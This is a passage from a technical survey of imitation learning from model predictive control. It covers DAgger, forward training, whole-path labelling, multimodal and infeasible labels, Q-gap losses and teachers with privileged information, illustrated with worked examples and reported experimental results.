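so one round recovers the teacher exactly. A single nonzero state would have been enough. But without any disturbance, the run would have stayed at zero and added only more copies of (0, 0). Training runs therefore need the starting states and disturbances that the controller will meet in operation.

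DAgger works less well if the actuator can only deliver actions between −1 and 1. The teacher's action is then $-0.7y$, clipped to that range. If the same learner runs for 40 steps, the state grows to 12.2, and the last 12 labels are all −1. These large states dominate the least-squares fit, which gives a gain of about −0.14. The plant is stable only with a gain between −2.2 and −0.2, so the retrained learner is still unstable.

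More rounds barely help. The state now grows by only 6% per step and is still below 0.1 at the end of a run, so the new labels, though correct, carry almost no weight compared with those from the first bad run. If every run starts at 0.01, bringing the gain to −0.2 takes more than 700 further rounds.

One easy remedy is to use a learner that can represent the cut-off, such as a small ReLU network, which could fit all the labels at once. Another is to stop the first run after 28 states, before the labels reach the limit, which gives a gain of exactly −0.7. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) describes a heuristic that also stops runs early, in a simulated plasma. After a certain time, it ends a run if the electric energy exceeds a threshold, so that training concentrates on states from which recovery is still plausible.

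### The no-regret guarantee

The guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of making a series of choices when the loss function can change after each one. Here the choice in round $i$ is the learner $\hat\pi_i$. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average copying loss of a policy $\pi$ in the states visited in round $i$. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

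$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to0 .$$

Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over the past rounds. Online learning theorists call this rule Follow-the-Leader. For strongly convex losses, its regret $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

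The rest of the argument is short. If the learner acts alone, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its loss in the states it reaches itself. The best of the $N$ learners does at least as well as their average, so its loss on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. The recoverability bound from the previous section turns this into a bound on cost. After about $uT$ rounds (ignoring logarithms), some learner in the sequence satisfies

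$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher acts from then on.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which a linear model has when trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so retraining is not guaranteed to find the best policy in hindsight.

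The theory also requires far more rounds than practitioners usually run. About $T$ rounds are enough to make the regret negligible if each round provides unlimited runs, but with a fixed number of runs per round, Ross and colleagues' bound needs on the order of $T^2$ rounds. They expect a finer analysis to bring this back to about $T$. Mixing in the teacher adds another term to the bound. For the battery schedule, that term alone still exceeds the largest possible loss after 15 rounds, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

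The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy on all the aggregated states, and more rounds need not reduce it. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes it as a measure of how well the policy class can express the teacher. The linear learner with the limited actuator has a large $\varepsilon_N$ after its first long run, because no straight line fits the labels. The usual remedy is a larger network, but a small microcontroller may not have room for one.

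The recoverability bound doesn't suit continuous actions, so Ahn and colleagues use incremental stability instead. If the teacher's loop damps disturbances exponentially, with constants $C$ and $\rho$, the deviations from the teacher's run add up to at most $C/(1-\rho)$ times the total action error. In the scalar example, that factor is 2. Only the teacher's loop has to be stable, but the action error must be small in the states the learner visits, which are the states DAgger labels.

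### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart racing game, more demonstrations did not improve the cloned controller, but after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's controller never fell off the track.

The second game, Super Mario Bros., is closer to MPC because the teacher was a planner that could simulate the consequences of its actions. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller never learned what to do when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck. DAgger's later rounds included those situations, along with the planner's actions for getting out of them. Phasing the planner out with $\beta_i=0.5^{\,i-1}$ gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the learner acted alone from the second round. Learning was much slower with $\beta_i=0.9^{\,i-1}$.

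### Does querying save labels?

Foster and colleagues showed that, per labelled run, no method can beat cloning with log loss on every problem. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In each round of their variant of DAgger, the learner runs once and the teacher labels a single randomly chosen state from that run. With $n$ labels, the extra cost is at most

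$$uT\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Cloning with the same number of labels has only $n/T$ complete runs, and its guarantee is of order $RT\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest total cost of a run. Querying therefore has the better guarantee when $u$ is much smaller than $R$, that is, when the teacher can recover cheaply from a mistake.

Labeling isolated states may be harder for a human than demonstrating the task, which can cancel DAgger's advantage. An MPC needs about the same computation for both, one solve per state. In simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps, Li and Zhang's method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones. Their theorem assumes a deterministic teacher that the learner can represent exactly.

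### Forward training: one policy per time step

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, deals with drift by training a separate policy for each time step. It first trains $\hat\pi_0$ on labelled starting states. To train $\hat\pi_t$, it runs the finished policies $\hat\pi_0,\dots,\hat\pi_{t-1}$ from fresh starting states and has the teacher label the states they reach at step $t$. When the policies are deployed, $\hat\pi_t$ acts only at step $t$, after the same earlier policies, so its input states have exactly the distribution it trained on, and the analysis doesn't require an argument about regret. But a task of $T$ steps needs $T$ policies, trained in order, and the engineer can't stop training halfway and use the result.

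Ahn and colleagues adapted the method to MPC for linear systems with constraints. They made two changes.

The first was to copy a robust MPC instead of a standard one. A standard MPC may plan right up to the edge of its constraints, where even a small copying error can push the system over. An action error of size at most $\varepsilon/\|B\|$ shifts the next state by at most $\varepsilon$, so the robust MPC treats it as a disturbance of that size. It computes how far such disturbances could ever push the state from its planned course, and tightens the state and action limits by a corresponding margin. It then plans from a nearby state $\bar x_0$ of its own choosing, and applies

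$$\pi^\star(x)=\bar u_0+K(x-\bar x_0).$$

Here $\bar u_0$ is the first planned action, and the term with $K$ steers the real state back towards the plan. As long as the copying error stays within the allowance, the learned controller keeps the system stable and within its original constraints. A larger allowance lets the network copy less accurately, but the MPC must then plan under tighter constraints.

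The second change removed the need to learn a policy for every step. Near the target, a well-designed MPC has no active constraints, and it takes the same action as the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal controller for the same problem without constraints. The LQR multiplies the state by a fixed matrix $K$, so no learned policy is needed there. After each stage, the method runs a batch of test trajectories. If all of them have reached a region where the LQR can act indefinitely without breaking a constraint, training stops and the LQR takes over.

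Let $\tau$ be the number of steps the robust MPC needs to reach that region. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the required number of labelled states is at most of order

$$\frac{\min(\tau,T)}{\varepsilon\,\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ sets the permitted probability of failure. Once the task is longer than $\tau$, the horizon matters only through logarithms. The price of reliability is steep, however, since halving $\delta$ quadruples the bound. With $\tau=12$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the expression is already 48,000. The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the robust MPC exactly.

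In simulation, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Ahn and colleagues used randomly generated unstable systems with three or five state variables and one input, and ran them for 30 time steps. They measured the learned controller's cost as a multiple of the MPC's.

| System and method | MPC demonstrations | Cost relative to MPC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, cloning | 900 | above 40 |
| 3 variables, forward training | all settings tested | below 1.2 |
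| 5 variables, cloning | 900 | above 240 |
| 5 variables, forward training | 450 | below 1.13 |
| 5 variables, forward training | 210 | about 35 |
| 5 variables, forward training with switch to LQR | 180 | about 1.03 |

The switch to the LQR came after 12 steps, so only 12 policies had to be trained instead of 30. Cloning was still noticeably worse, even when it also switched to the LQR.

These results show that drift can ruin a cloned MPC even in small systems, well below the size that Simchowitz and colleagues' worst-case theorem for unstable plants requires. But Ahn and colleagues saw little difference between the methods on several systems with two state variables, so cloning seems worth trying first on problems that small. The experiments left out the MPC's terminal constraint, so they do not test the theorem's exact setting.

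Memory is another obstacle. Each policy was a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 5,450 parameters for the five-variable system. At four bytes per parameter, 12 policies take about 260 kB, much more than the 32 kB of working memory on Karg and Lucia's microcontroller, whereas DAgger needs only one network.

### Labelling a whole path

DAgger and forward training normally keep only the first action of each solution. *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole solution. The teacher is a solver that computes the optimal path from a given state to the end of the task. Every point on the path supplies a state and an action, so a single solve can yield dozens or hundreds of labels.

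Their method, POPS, also lets the learner act for longer and longer stretches:

1. Solve for complete optimal paths from a set of starting states and train a first network on them.
2. Run the network from the same starting states, but only up to a chosen time $t_1$.
3. Solve for new optimal paths from the states it has reached at $t_1$ to the end of the task. Replace the old data after $t_1$ with these paths, and retrain.
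4. Repeat with later times $t_2$, $t_3$ and so on.

Forward training would need a solve at every time step, whereas POPS can work with two or three well-spaced times. DAgger would run the first network to the end and label the late states too. Zhang, Long and colleagues argue that those states may be irrelevant or misleading if the network is still poor. The long first run spoiled the fit in the scalar example in much the same way.

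They prove that POPS has an advantage on one simple problem, a one-variable system in which each computed path contains a small constant error in the action. If the errors have a nonzero average, the extra cost of cloning and of one round of DAgger grows with the square of the task's duration $T$, while that of POPS stays below a limit that does not depend on $T$. If the errors average to zero, the lower bound for DAgger grows only linearly. The theorem therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that the labels are biased, which may not hold for an accurate MPC solver.

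The simulation results are more mixed. The two tasks were landing a quadrotor with 12 state variables and moving a robot arm with seven joints. The comparison used a modified DAgger that also kept whole paths. The table gives the mean ratio of the learned controller's cost to the optimal cost.

| Task | POPS | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 500 starting states | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Quadrotor, 300 starting states | 1.34 | 1.50 |
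| Arm, short movement | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Arm, longer movement | 1.36 | 1.63 or 1.85 |

DAgger did as well as POPS when the first network was reasonably good. On the longer arm movement, DAgger did worse when it sampled states later in the run. Another round of DAgger added 400 paths but raised the ratio of its result to the optimum from 1.85 to 1.93. POPS was not fully reliable on this task either. Its best network came within 2% of the optimum, but its average over five attempts, with ratios capped at 2, was 36% above the optimum.

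Both methods clearly beat cloning on the quadrotor. A controller cloned from 1,500 optimal paths with random starting states still had a cost 2.15 times the optimum. POPS also solved 1,500 problems in total.

With whole-path labels, an MPC teacher plans the later actions over only the steps left in its prediction horizon, but it would use the full horizon if it replanned from those states. The planned and replanned actions agree if the terminal cost correctly accounts for everything after the horizon, and should roughly agree if the plan already reaches the target. With a short horizon and a crude terminal cost, the later actions may be poor labels.

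### A time-optimal controller after 1,441 rounds

The Furuta pendulum of De Baecke and colleagues is a demanding test for these methods. Every plan of its time-optimal MPC must end exactly at the target, and such controllers tend to switch abruptly between full effort in opposite directions. A smooth network needs dense data around those switches.

De Baecke and colleagues started with 15,601 labelled points on a grid and then ran 1,441 rounds of running, querying and retraining. Each round added at most 15 new MPC trajectories. The total came to 1,189,320 points, which a filter reduced to 708,312 by removing redundant ones.

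They choose which states to query differently from plain DAgger. The network has a second output that predicts how long the system still needs to reach the target. Along a time-optimal run, this prediction should fall by 30 ms with every 30 ms step. A lasting departure from that pattern suggests that the network has made a consequential mistake, so the algorithm samples states near the departure and just before it, favouring early and severe departures. A small error from which the system soon recovers causes no lasting departure and triggers no query. With this rule, the network reached the same failure rate as with uniform DAgger sampling, using less than half the data and about a third of the time.

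The finished network and the MPC then ran in simulation from the same 1,000 random starting states, with 3.6 seconds to reach the target.

| Outcome | Share of starts |
|---|---|
| Both converged | 91.5% |
| Only the network converged | 4.2% |
| Only the MPC converged | 4.3% |

Overall, the network succeeded in 95.7% of cases and the MPC in 95.8%. The shares add up to 100%, so there was no start from which both failed, and the network evidently did not just inherit the MPC's failures. An engineer who needs the network to work wherever the MPC does would still have to deal with the 4.3% of starts from which only the MPC succeeded.

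The network was also slower, with a median time of 1.62 seconds against the MPC's 1.35. In some runs it reached the target first, so the MPC's solutions were not always time-optimal. De Baecke and colleagues suspect that conflicting labels from different local optima account for some of the remaining gap. On the physical pendulum, the network swung the rod up and balanced it in the reported runs, with some rapid oscillation in the control signal near the top.

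The result is good evidence that repeated querying can produce a close copy of a difficult nonlinear MPC. It does not isolate the effect of querying, because the system also used weighted training data and a safety filter on the network's output.

### What the labels cost

The computing time for labels is the number of solves multiplied by the time per solve. For the pendulum, that time depends heavily on how many labels each solve provides.

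| Assumption | Solves | Time per solve | Total on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solve per point | 1,189,320 | 50 ms (assumed) | 16.5 hours |
| One solve per point | 1,189,320 | 114 ms (measured mean) | 37.7 hours |
| One solve per 60-point path | 19,822 | 114 ms (measured mean) | 38 minutes |

The last row is probably closest to what happened. De Baecke and colleagues count 15 trajectories as 900 points, or 60 each, which matches the MPC's 60-step horizon. The total is also an exact multiple of 60. Even if every solve took as long as the slowest one they measured, 733 ms, the labels would take only about four hours. These figures leave out failed solves, finding good initial guesses, and retraining. At 70 passes through the data per round, retraining came to about 100,000 passes and may well have taken longer than the labelling.

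The first two rows are the better guide for an MPC that yields only one usable action per solve. The labels within a round are independent, so an engineer can compute them in parallel on many processors. The rounds have to run in sequence, because each one needs the learner from the round before. A few rounds with many queries therefore finish sooner on a large computer than many rounds with few queries, even if they need more labels in total. Li and Zhang's method uses one label per round, so parallel solving does not speed it up.

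Many of the labels in a long DAgger run are unnecessary. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that plain DAgger made about 15,500 queries on a simulated double pendulum, but had matched the expert's performance after an average of 600 to 3,400, depending on the size of the initial dataset. *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) allowed up to 12,000 additional labels for a power converter, in states where the learner and teacher disagreed, and found that a few thousand brought most of the improvement.

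## What the controller's answers can teach and where they mislead

DAgger determines the states in which to query the teacher and assumes that the answers are worth copying. They usually are for a linear MPC with a quadratic cost, because each feasible state then has exactly one best action. Theoretical work such as *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) relies on that uniqueness. In other problems, a state may have several best actions or none. Even a correct label doesn't show how much a deviation from it would worsen performance, and the teacher may have computed it from information that the learner's sensors don't provide.

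### Two right answers and a wrong average

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a round obstacle. Steering 40° left and steering 40° right are equally good, so different initial guesses can put both labels in the training set for nearly identical states. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the labels, 0°, which sends the robot into the obstacle. More data only brings the network's prediction closer to that average.

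Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, using a plant with one state variable, $x_{t+1}=x_t^2-u_t^2$. The MPC looks one step ahead and minimises $x_0^2+x_1^2$. Both $u=x$ and $u=-x$ bring the state to zero in one step, so they are equally good. The researchers started the solver from either answer at random and trained a small network on the results. The network could represent $u=x$, but it learned to output roughly zero everywhere. With $u=0$, a state of 0.5 moves to 0.25 instead of 0, and a state of 1 stays at 1.

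Their remedy is to learn from the optimal cost instead of the action. Several actions may tie for best, but the cost they achieve is a single number, so averaging does no harm. Training has two stages:

1. Solve the MPC problem in many states, record the optimal total cost $V(x)$, and train one network, $\hat V$, to predict it.
2. Train a second network, the policy, to minimise
$$\ell\big(x,\pi_\theta(x)\big)+\hat V\big(f(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big),$$
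where $\ell$ is the cost of the current step and $f$ is the model.

The second stage scores an action by its immediate cost plus the predicted cost of continuing from the resulting state, and uses no action labels. In the small example, with the exact $V(x)=x^2$, this score is $x^2+(x^2-u^2)^2$. It is lowest at $u=x$ and $u=-x$, and higher by $x^4$ at their average, $u=0$. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the average and settles on one of the good answers.

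Milios and colleagues also simulated the obstacle problem. A robot moves 0.05 units per step, must avoid a disc of radius 0.5, and should return to a centre line. They ran each controller from 500 random starting points for 100 steps. Besides the two networks, they tested a controller that tries 100 possible actions at every step and picks the one with the lowest second-stage score.

| Controller | Steps spent inside the obstacle | Average cost | Time per action |
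|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned network | 861 | 3.6 | 3.8 µs |
| Network trained on the learned cost | 108 | 0.31 | 3.8 µs |
| Direct minimisation of the same score | 185 | 0.24 | 2,500 µs |

Some runs started so close to the obstacle that no controller could have avoided it. Direct minimisation spent more steps inside the obstacle than the second network, but its violations were less severe.

The word "consistent" in the title refers to a theorem that, as the number of sampled states grows, the trained policy converges to one that minimises the score in every state. The theorem requires at least one such policy to be continuous and representable by the network. The small example meets this requirement, but the obstacle problem doesn't, because the best route switches from passing above the obstacle to passing below it as the starting state crosses the centre line. A continuous network can't switch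 abruptly, so it steers more or less straight ahead in a thin band of states around that line. Training on the cost should keep this band narrow, because those actions score badly, but can't remove it. A separate stability guarantee weakens as $\hat V$ becomes less accurate, and it was probably loose in the obstacle test, where the relative error of $\hat V$ reached about 0.7.

A simpler precaution is to always start the solver from the same kind of initial guess, such as one that passes on the left. Nearby states then mostly receive compatible labels and ordinary cloning can work, though the robot will sometimes take the longer way round.

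### When the teacher has no answer

A drifting learner may leave the feasible set, and DAgger then queries the teacher in a state where the optimisation problem has no solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that disturbances, model errors and estimation errors can also make the problem infeasible in ordinary operation, after which an MPC with hard constraints needs a backup controller.

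The engineer could discard states where the MPC has no feasible solution, but then the learner gets no guidance on how to recover from them. One alternative is to project each of these states to the nearest feasible one and use the MPC's action there. Another is to soften the constraints, which lets the MPC violate them with a penalty.

In the small system from Ghezzi's lecture (next position $p+v+u$, next speed $v+0.5u$), projection and a softened MPC can give the same label. At position 5 and speed 2, even full braking, $u=-1$, breaks the position limit of 5. If the MPC has a horizon of at least two steps and no terminal set, the nearest feasible state is position 4.5 and speed 1.5. Full braking is the only permitted action there, so the projected label is −1. A softened MPC with a large penalty on violations also brakes fully, because that makes the overshoot as small as possible. The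 position goes to 6, 6.5, 6.5 and 6 before returning to 5.

The two labels agree here, but the projected label is the right action for a different state. The plan behind it predicts a position of 5 at the next step, when the real system will be at 6, and its predicted cost is equally wrong. The projected label also depends on how the engineer measures distance, because changing the unit of speed changes which feasible state is nearest. Ahn and colleagues' robust MPC also plans from a nearby state, but it adds a feedback term that corrects for the difference. A softened label is the best available action for the state the learner actually reached, given the penalty the engineer assigned to each violation, so poorly chosen penalties can produce a poor label.

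Softening can also change the labels in feasible states. Suppose the MPC minimises $u^2$ and a constraint requires $u\le-1$. The hard-constrained answer is −1. With a penalty of $z$ per unit of violation, the softened answer is still −1 for any $z$ of at least 2, but with $z=1$ it is −0.5, and the controller breaks a constraint it could have kept. The threshold of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the optimal objective value would fall if the constraint were relaxed. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) states that, in general, a linear penalty is exact, meaning that the MPC keeps the constraints whenever it can, if the penalty weight exceeds the constraints' multipliers. The multipliers vary from state to state, so the paper fixes the sum of the other objective weights to keep them bounded. A purely quadratic penalty is not exact in this example; a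 penalty of $9(u+1)^2$ for a violation gives $u=-0.9$.

With an exact penalty, softening the constraints leaves the teacher's policy unchanged inside the feasible set and extends it outside, which makes it the better default for DAgger. It also suits the method of Milios and colleagues, which needs an optimal cost for every state. They collected data inside the obstacle, where a hard-constrained MPC would have returned no solution, and $\hat V$ learned from those points that the obstacle has a high cost. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) used softened constraints for nearly 2.3 million labels for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, to capture how sharply the policy changes near the edge of the feasible set, and describes this choice as heuristic.

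When constraints differ in importance, a single set of penalties for violating them may be hard to choose. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) has the designer rank the constraints instead. The controller relaxes the least important ones first and moves up the ranking only if a trained network predicts that the problem is still infeasible.

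A safety filter corrects the learner's action but doesn't produce a label for an infeasible state. De Baecke and colleagues built one into the last layer of their pendulum network and added a term to the training loss that rises steeply as the unfiltered action approaches the edge of the safe range. If the filter is stricter than the MPC's own constraints, they recommend adding the filter's constraint to the MPC. Otherwise the network learns actions that the filter will override.

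### Equal errors with unequal costs

Squared error depends only on the size of a deviation, so a two-degree steering error counts the same on an empty straight as beside a wall. A human teacher could only say that the error beside the wall is worse, but an MPC can calculate how much worse.

Let $Q(x,u)$ be the lowest cost the MPC can achieve from state $x$ when its first action must be $u$ and the solver optimises the rest. The exact Q-gap compares the learner's action with the teacher's:

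$$\Delta_Q(x)=Q\big(x,\pi_\theta(x)\big)-Q\big(x,\pi^\star(x)\big).$$

The gap can't be negative, because fixing the first action only removes options. It is zero exactly when the learner chooses one of the teacher's best actions, even if there are several, so this loss also avoids the averaging problem.

The recoverability proof split the learner's extra cost into one term per step, which is the cost added when the learner takes one action and the teacher controls the system afterward. The Q-gap estimates each term using the MPC's model and finite prediction horizon.

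Near the teacher's action, and away from points where the active constraints change, the gap is approximately quadratic. For an action error $e$,

$$\Delta_Q\approx \tfrac12\,e^\top H e,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Q$ with respect to the action. With a single action, this is just a weight times $e^2$. An error of 0.1 costs $1\times0.1^2=0.01$ where the weight is 1, and $25\times0.1^2=0.25$ where it is 25. Squared error gives 0.01 in both cases.

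Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, derive the weight for a linear model with no active constraints:

$$\tfrac12H=R+S+B^\top P_1B .$$

$R$ is the penalty on the action and $S$ is the penalty on changing it from one step to the next. The last term is the future cost, where $B$ converts an action error into a state error and $P_1$ gives the cost of that state error over the rest of the plan. None of these matrices depends on the state, so in this simple case with one action, the Q-gap is squared error multiplied by a constant. Training on it is then essentially the same as training on squared error. The Q-gap becomes useful when there are several actions with different consequences, when different constraints become active, or when the dynamics are nonlinear.

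The choice of loss also matters only if the learner has to compromise. A network that can copy the teacher exactly will have no error under either loss. Suppose a small network must output the same action in two states, where the teacher's actions are 0 and 1 and the Q-gap weights are 1 and 25. Minimising squared error gives an action of 0.5 and a total Q-gap of 0.25 + 6.25 = 6.5, while minimising the Q-gap gives an action of about 0.96 and reduces the total to about 0.96.

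The main drawback is computing time. An action label stays valid throughout training, but the learner's action changes with every update, so each evaluation of the Q-gap requires solving the restricted problem again. If that problem takes as long to solve as the original, each pass through the training data takes as much computing as labelling it did. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gradient requires no extra computing, because it equals the multiplier of the constraint that fixes the first action, which the solver computes anyway.

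Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation. They solve the full problem once per state, linearize the model and constraints around the solution, and score the learner's actions with the resulting quadratic problem. This also makes the loss convex in the action, whereas the exact $Q$ of a nonlinear problem can have misleading slopes. They tested both versions on a simulated cart that balances a pole, collecting states with DAgger. They report far fewer constraint violations than with squared error, at a similar or lower running cost.

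Vu and colleagues tested the exact version on a small vehicle driving at 0.15 m/s around an indoor track. They trained networks on squared error, on the Q-gap, and on a combination of the two with a stability term, each with and without a certified form of DAgger. The MPC itself had a root-mean-square lateral error of 4.15 cm.

| Training loss | Lateral error, without / with DAgger | Mean Q-gap, without / with DAgger |
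|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.65 / 4.66 cm | 0.0216 / 0.0097 |
| Q-gap | 5.58 / 3.94 cm | 0.0152 / 0.0192 |
| Combination | 4.30 / 3.88 cm | 0.0350 / 0.0165 |

These results give only modest support to the Q-gap as a training loss. Without DAgger, it lowered the mean gap but hardly changed the tracking. Plain squared error with DAgger gave the smallest gap and the smallest average steering error, 1.82°, yet that network tracked the path less accurately than the other two DAgger networks. One reason may be that each controller visits different states, so the averages are not directly comparable. The gap also measures cost on the MPC's model, and two of the networks tracked the real path better than the MPC did. DAgger reduced the lateral error under every loss, which is the clearest pattern in the table.

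### Weighting states by how often they occur

An engineer with a very small network can also choose the states where it should be most accurate. Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues did this in *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026, first published in an engineering journal in 2024). They used a network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons for a power converter that needs a new command every 20 microseconds.

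They labelled a million states spread evenly over the converter's whole operating range. They then recorded the converter running under the MPC, estimated how densely the recorded states filled each region, and weighted every training example by

$$w(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{operation}}(x)}{p_{\text{training}}(x)} .$$

| Measure (root mean square) | Unweighted network | Weighted network | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
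| Copying error over the whole range | 0.152 | 0.168 | – |
| Copying error in recorded states | 0.0385 | 0.0259 | – |
| Voltage error on the hardware | 0.853 | 0.622 | 0.594 |

The weighted network was about 10% less accurate over the whole range, but its error in common states fell by a third, and it performed nearly as well as the MPC on the hardware. It did worse in conditions missing from the recording. With the load disconnected, for example, it held the voltage with a relatively large steady error.

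These weights reflect how often a state occurs, not how much an error there would worsen control. They also come from the MPC's own run, so they underweight the states a drifting learner would reach. The evenly spread data partly offset this. Networks trained only on the recording couldn't keep the converter within its operating limits. Recording the learner's states instead, as DAgger does, and multiplying each state's frequency by its Q-gap weight would make the training loss better reflect how much each error worsens control.

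### The slope of the policy

A solver can also supply the slope of the teacher's policy, meaning how the best action would change if the state changed slightly. Ghezzi's lecture describes Sobolev training, which Lüken, Brandner and Lucia proposed for this purpose in 2023. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\|\pi_\theta(x)-\pi^\star(x)\|^2+\alpha\left\|\frac{\partial\pi_\theta}{\partial x}(x)-\frac{\partial\pi^\star}{\partial x}(x)\right\|^2 .$$

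The scalar plant $y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)$ shows why learning from the teacher's slope could help against drift. Its demonstrations contained only the pair (0, 0), which any gain fits. Adding the teacher's slope at that point, −0.7, determines the gain without any queries elsewhere. But the slope is only valid locally, so it doesn't show that the actuator saturates further out. It also doesn't exist where the teacher jumps between two answers.

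### A teacher that knows more than the learner

A simulator gives the MPC the exact state, including quantities that no sensor on the real device measures, but the learner gets only measurements. In Espin and colleagues' battery charger, the teacher receives the cell's internal state and electrochemical parameters, while the learner receives the voltage, surface temperature and current over the last 20 steps, plus the target charge. They used a recurrent network, which processes the measurements in sequence, and added noise to the voltages and temperatures during training.

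Let $h$ be the history available to the learner. Several true states may be consistent with the same history, each with its own label, and the policy that minimises squared error is their average:

$$\pi_\theta(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^\star(x)\mid h\big].$$

In one important case, this average is exactly right. If the plant is linear, the cost quadratic, the noise Gaussian and there are no constraints, the teacher's policy is $\pi^\star(x)=Kx$ for a fixed matrix $K$. Then

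$$\mathbb{E}[Kx\mid h]=K\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid h],$$

so the average action is the teacher's action at the average state. A classic result of control theory says that this is the best possible controller for someone with only the measurements. A Kalman filter computes $\mathbb{E}[x\mid h]$, and a network with enough memory can learn to do the same. It will still do worse than the teacher, but only because it has less information.

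Constraints break this equality. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator can only deliver actions between −1 and 1, and $y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The teacher's actions are 0 and −1, so the learner outputs their average, −0.5. At the average state, 2, the teacher would have applied −1. If $y$ is 4, the learner's action lets it grow to 4.3, whereas −1 would have reduced it to 3.8.

Averaging the teacher's labels is most dangerous when an error in one direction does far more harm than an error in the other. Suppose a healthy battery cell tolerates 10 amperes and a worn one only 4, 90% of cells are healthy, and the learner can't yet tell which kind it has. The average label is 9.4 amperes. If each unused ampere carries a penalty of 1 and exceeding the limit carries a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is about 100.5 for charging at the average label and 5.4 for charging every cell at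 4 amperes. The teacher was given each cell's limit, so it never had to be cautious and never labeled a healthy cell with 4 amperes. Insulin dosing has a similar asymmetry, because too much insulin can quickly become dangerous.

A fully informed teacher also has no need to explore. Take a plant $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$, where $b$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher is given $b$ and applies $u=-x/b$, which brings the state to zero in one step. At $x=1$, its labels are −1 and 1, so a learner that isn't given $b$ outputs their average, 0. The state then stays at 1, which reveals nothing about $b$, and the average label at the next step is 0 again. A small test action of 0.1 would reveal $b$ in one step, but the teacher never demonstrates one. DAgger doesn't help, because every new label still comes from a teacher that is given $b$.

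The engineer can remedy one-sided risk by giving the teacher only the information the learner will have. One way is to run the MPC on an estimated state and tighten its constraints enough to cover the other plausible states. In the battery example, the MPC's answer would then be 4 amperes until the measurements ruled out a worn cell. This requires a good estimator and usually an MPC that takes longer to solve, though all the solving still happens before deployment. Teaching the learner to run tests is harder, because the MPC would have to plan for what its actions might reveal.

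### Copying the previous action

A longer history helps the learner infer the hidden state, but including past actions is risky because controllers often change their actions slowly. If a teacher switches its action only 10 times in 1,000 steps, a network that repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time on the teacher's data. In operation, that network would repeat its first action forever.

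The learner is more likely to learn this shortcut when the teacher has information that the learner lacks. The previous action in a demonstration reveals something about the true state, because the teacher had access to that state when choosing it. In operation, the previous action reflects only the learner's own guess about the state, but the learner still uses it as evidence of the true state.

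Removing past actions from the input isn't always possible. Vu and colleagues' network needs the previous steering command because its teacher limits and penalises changes in steering. Espin and colleagues' learner needs the past current to interpret the voltage. DAgger is a better remedy in these cases. When the learner gets stuck repeating an action, the teacher labels each of those steps with the right action, so the repetition increases the training loss.

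### Off-road driving with cheap sensors

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) describes an early hardware test of a better-informed MPC teacher, using a one-fifth-scale off-road car that weighed 22 kg. The car had to drive around a dirt track about 3 metres wide at a target speed of 7.5 m/s, with new steering and throttle commands 50 times a second.

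The teacher planned two seconds ahead and located the car with satellite positioning and an inertial sensor, which cost more than $6,000. The learner had one camera and wheel-speed sensors, which cost less than $500. Its network, with about 10 million parameters, converted a small image and the wheel speeds directly into commands. It received no past actions, so it couldn't learn to repeat them. Pan and colleagues trained it on absolute error instead of squared error to limit the influence of outliers, which means it learned to approximate the median of the teacher's actions instead of the mean.

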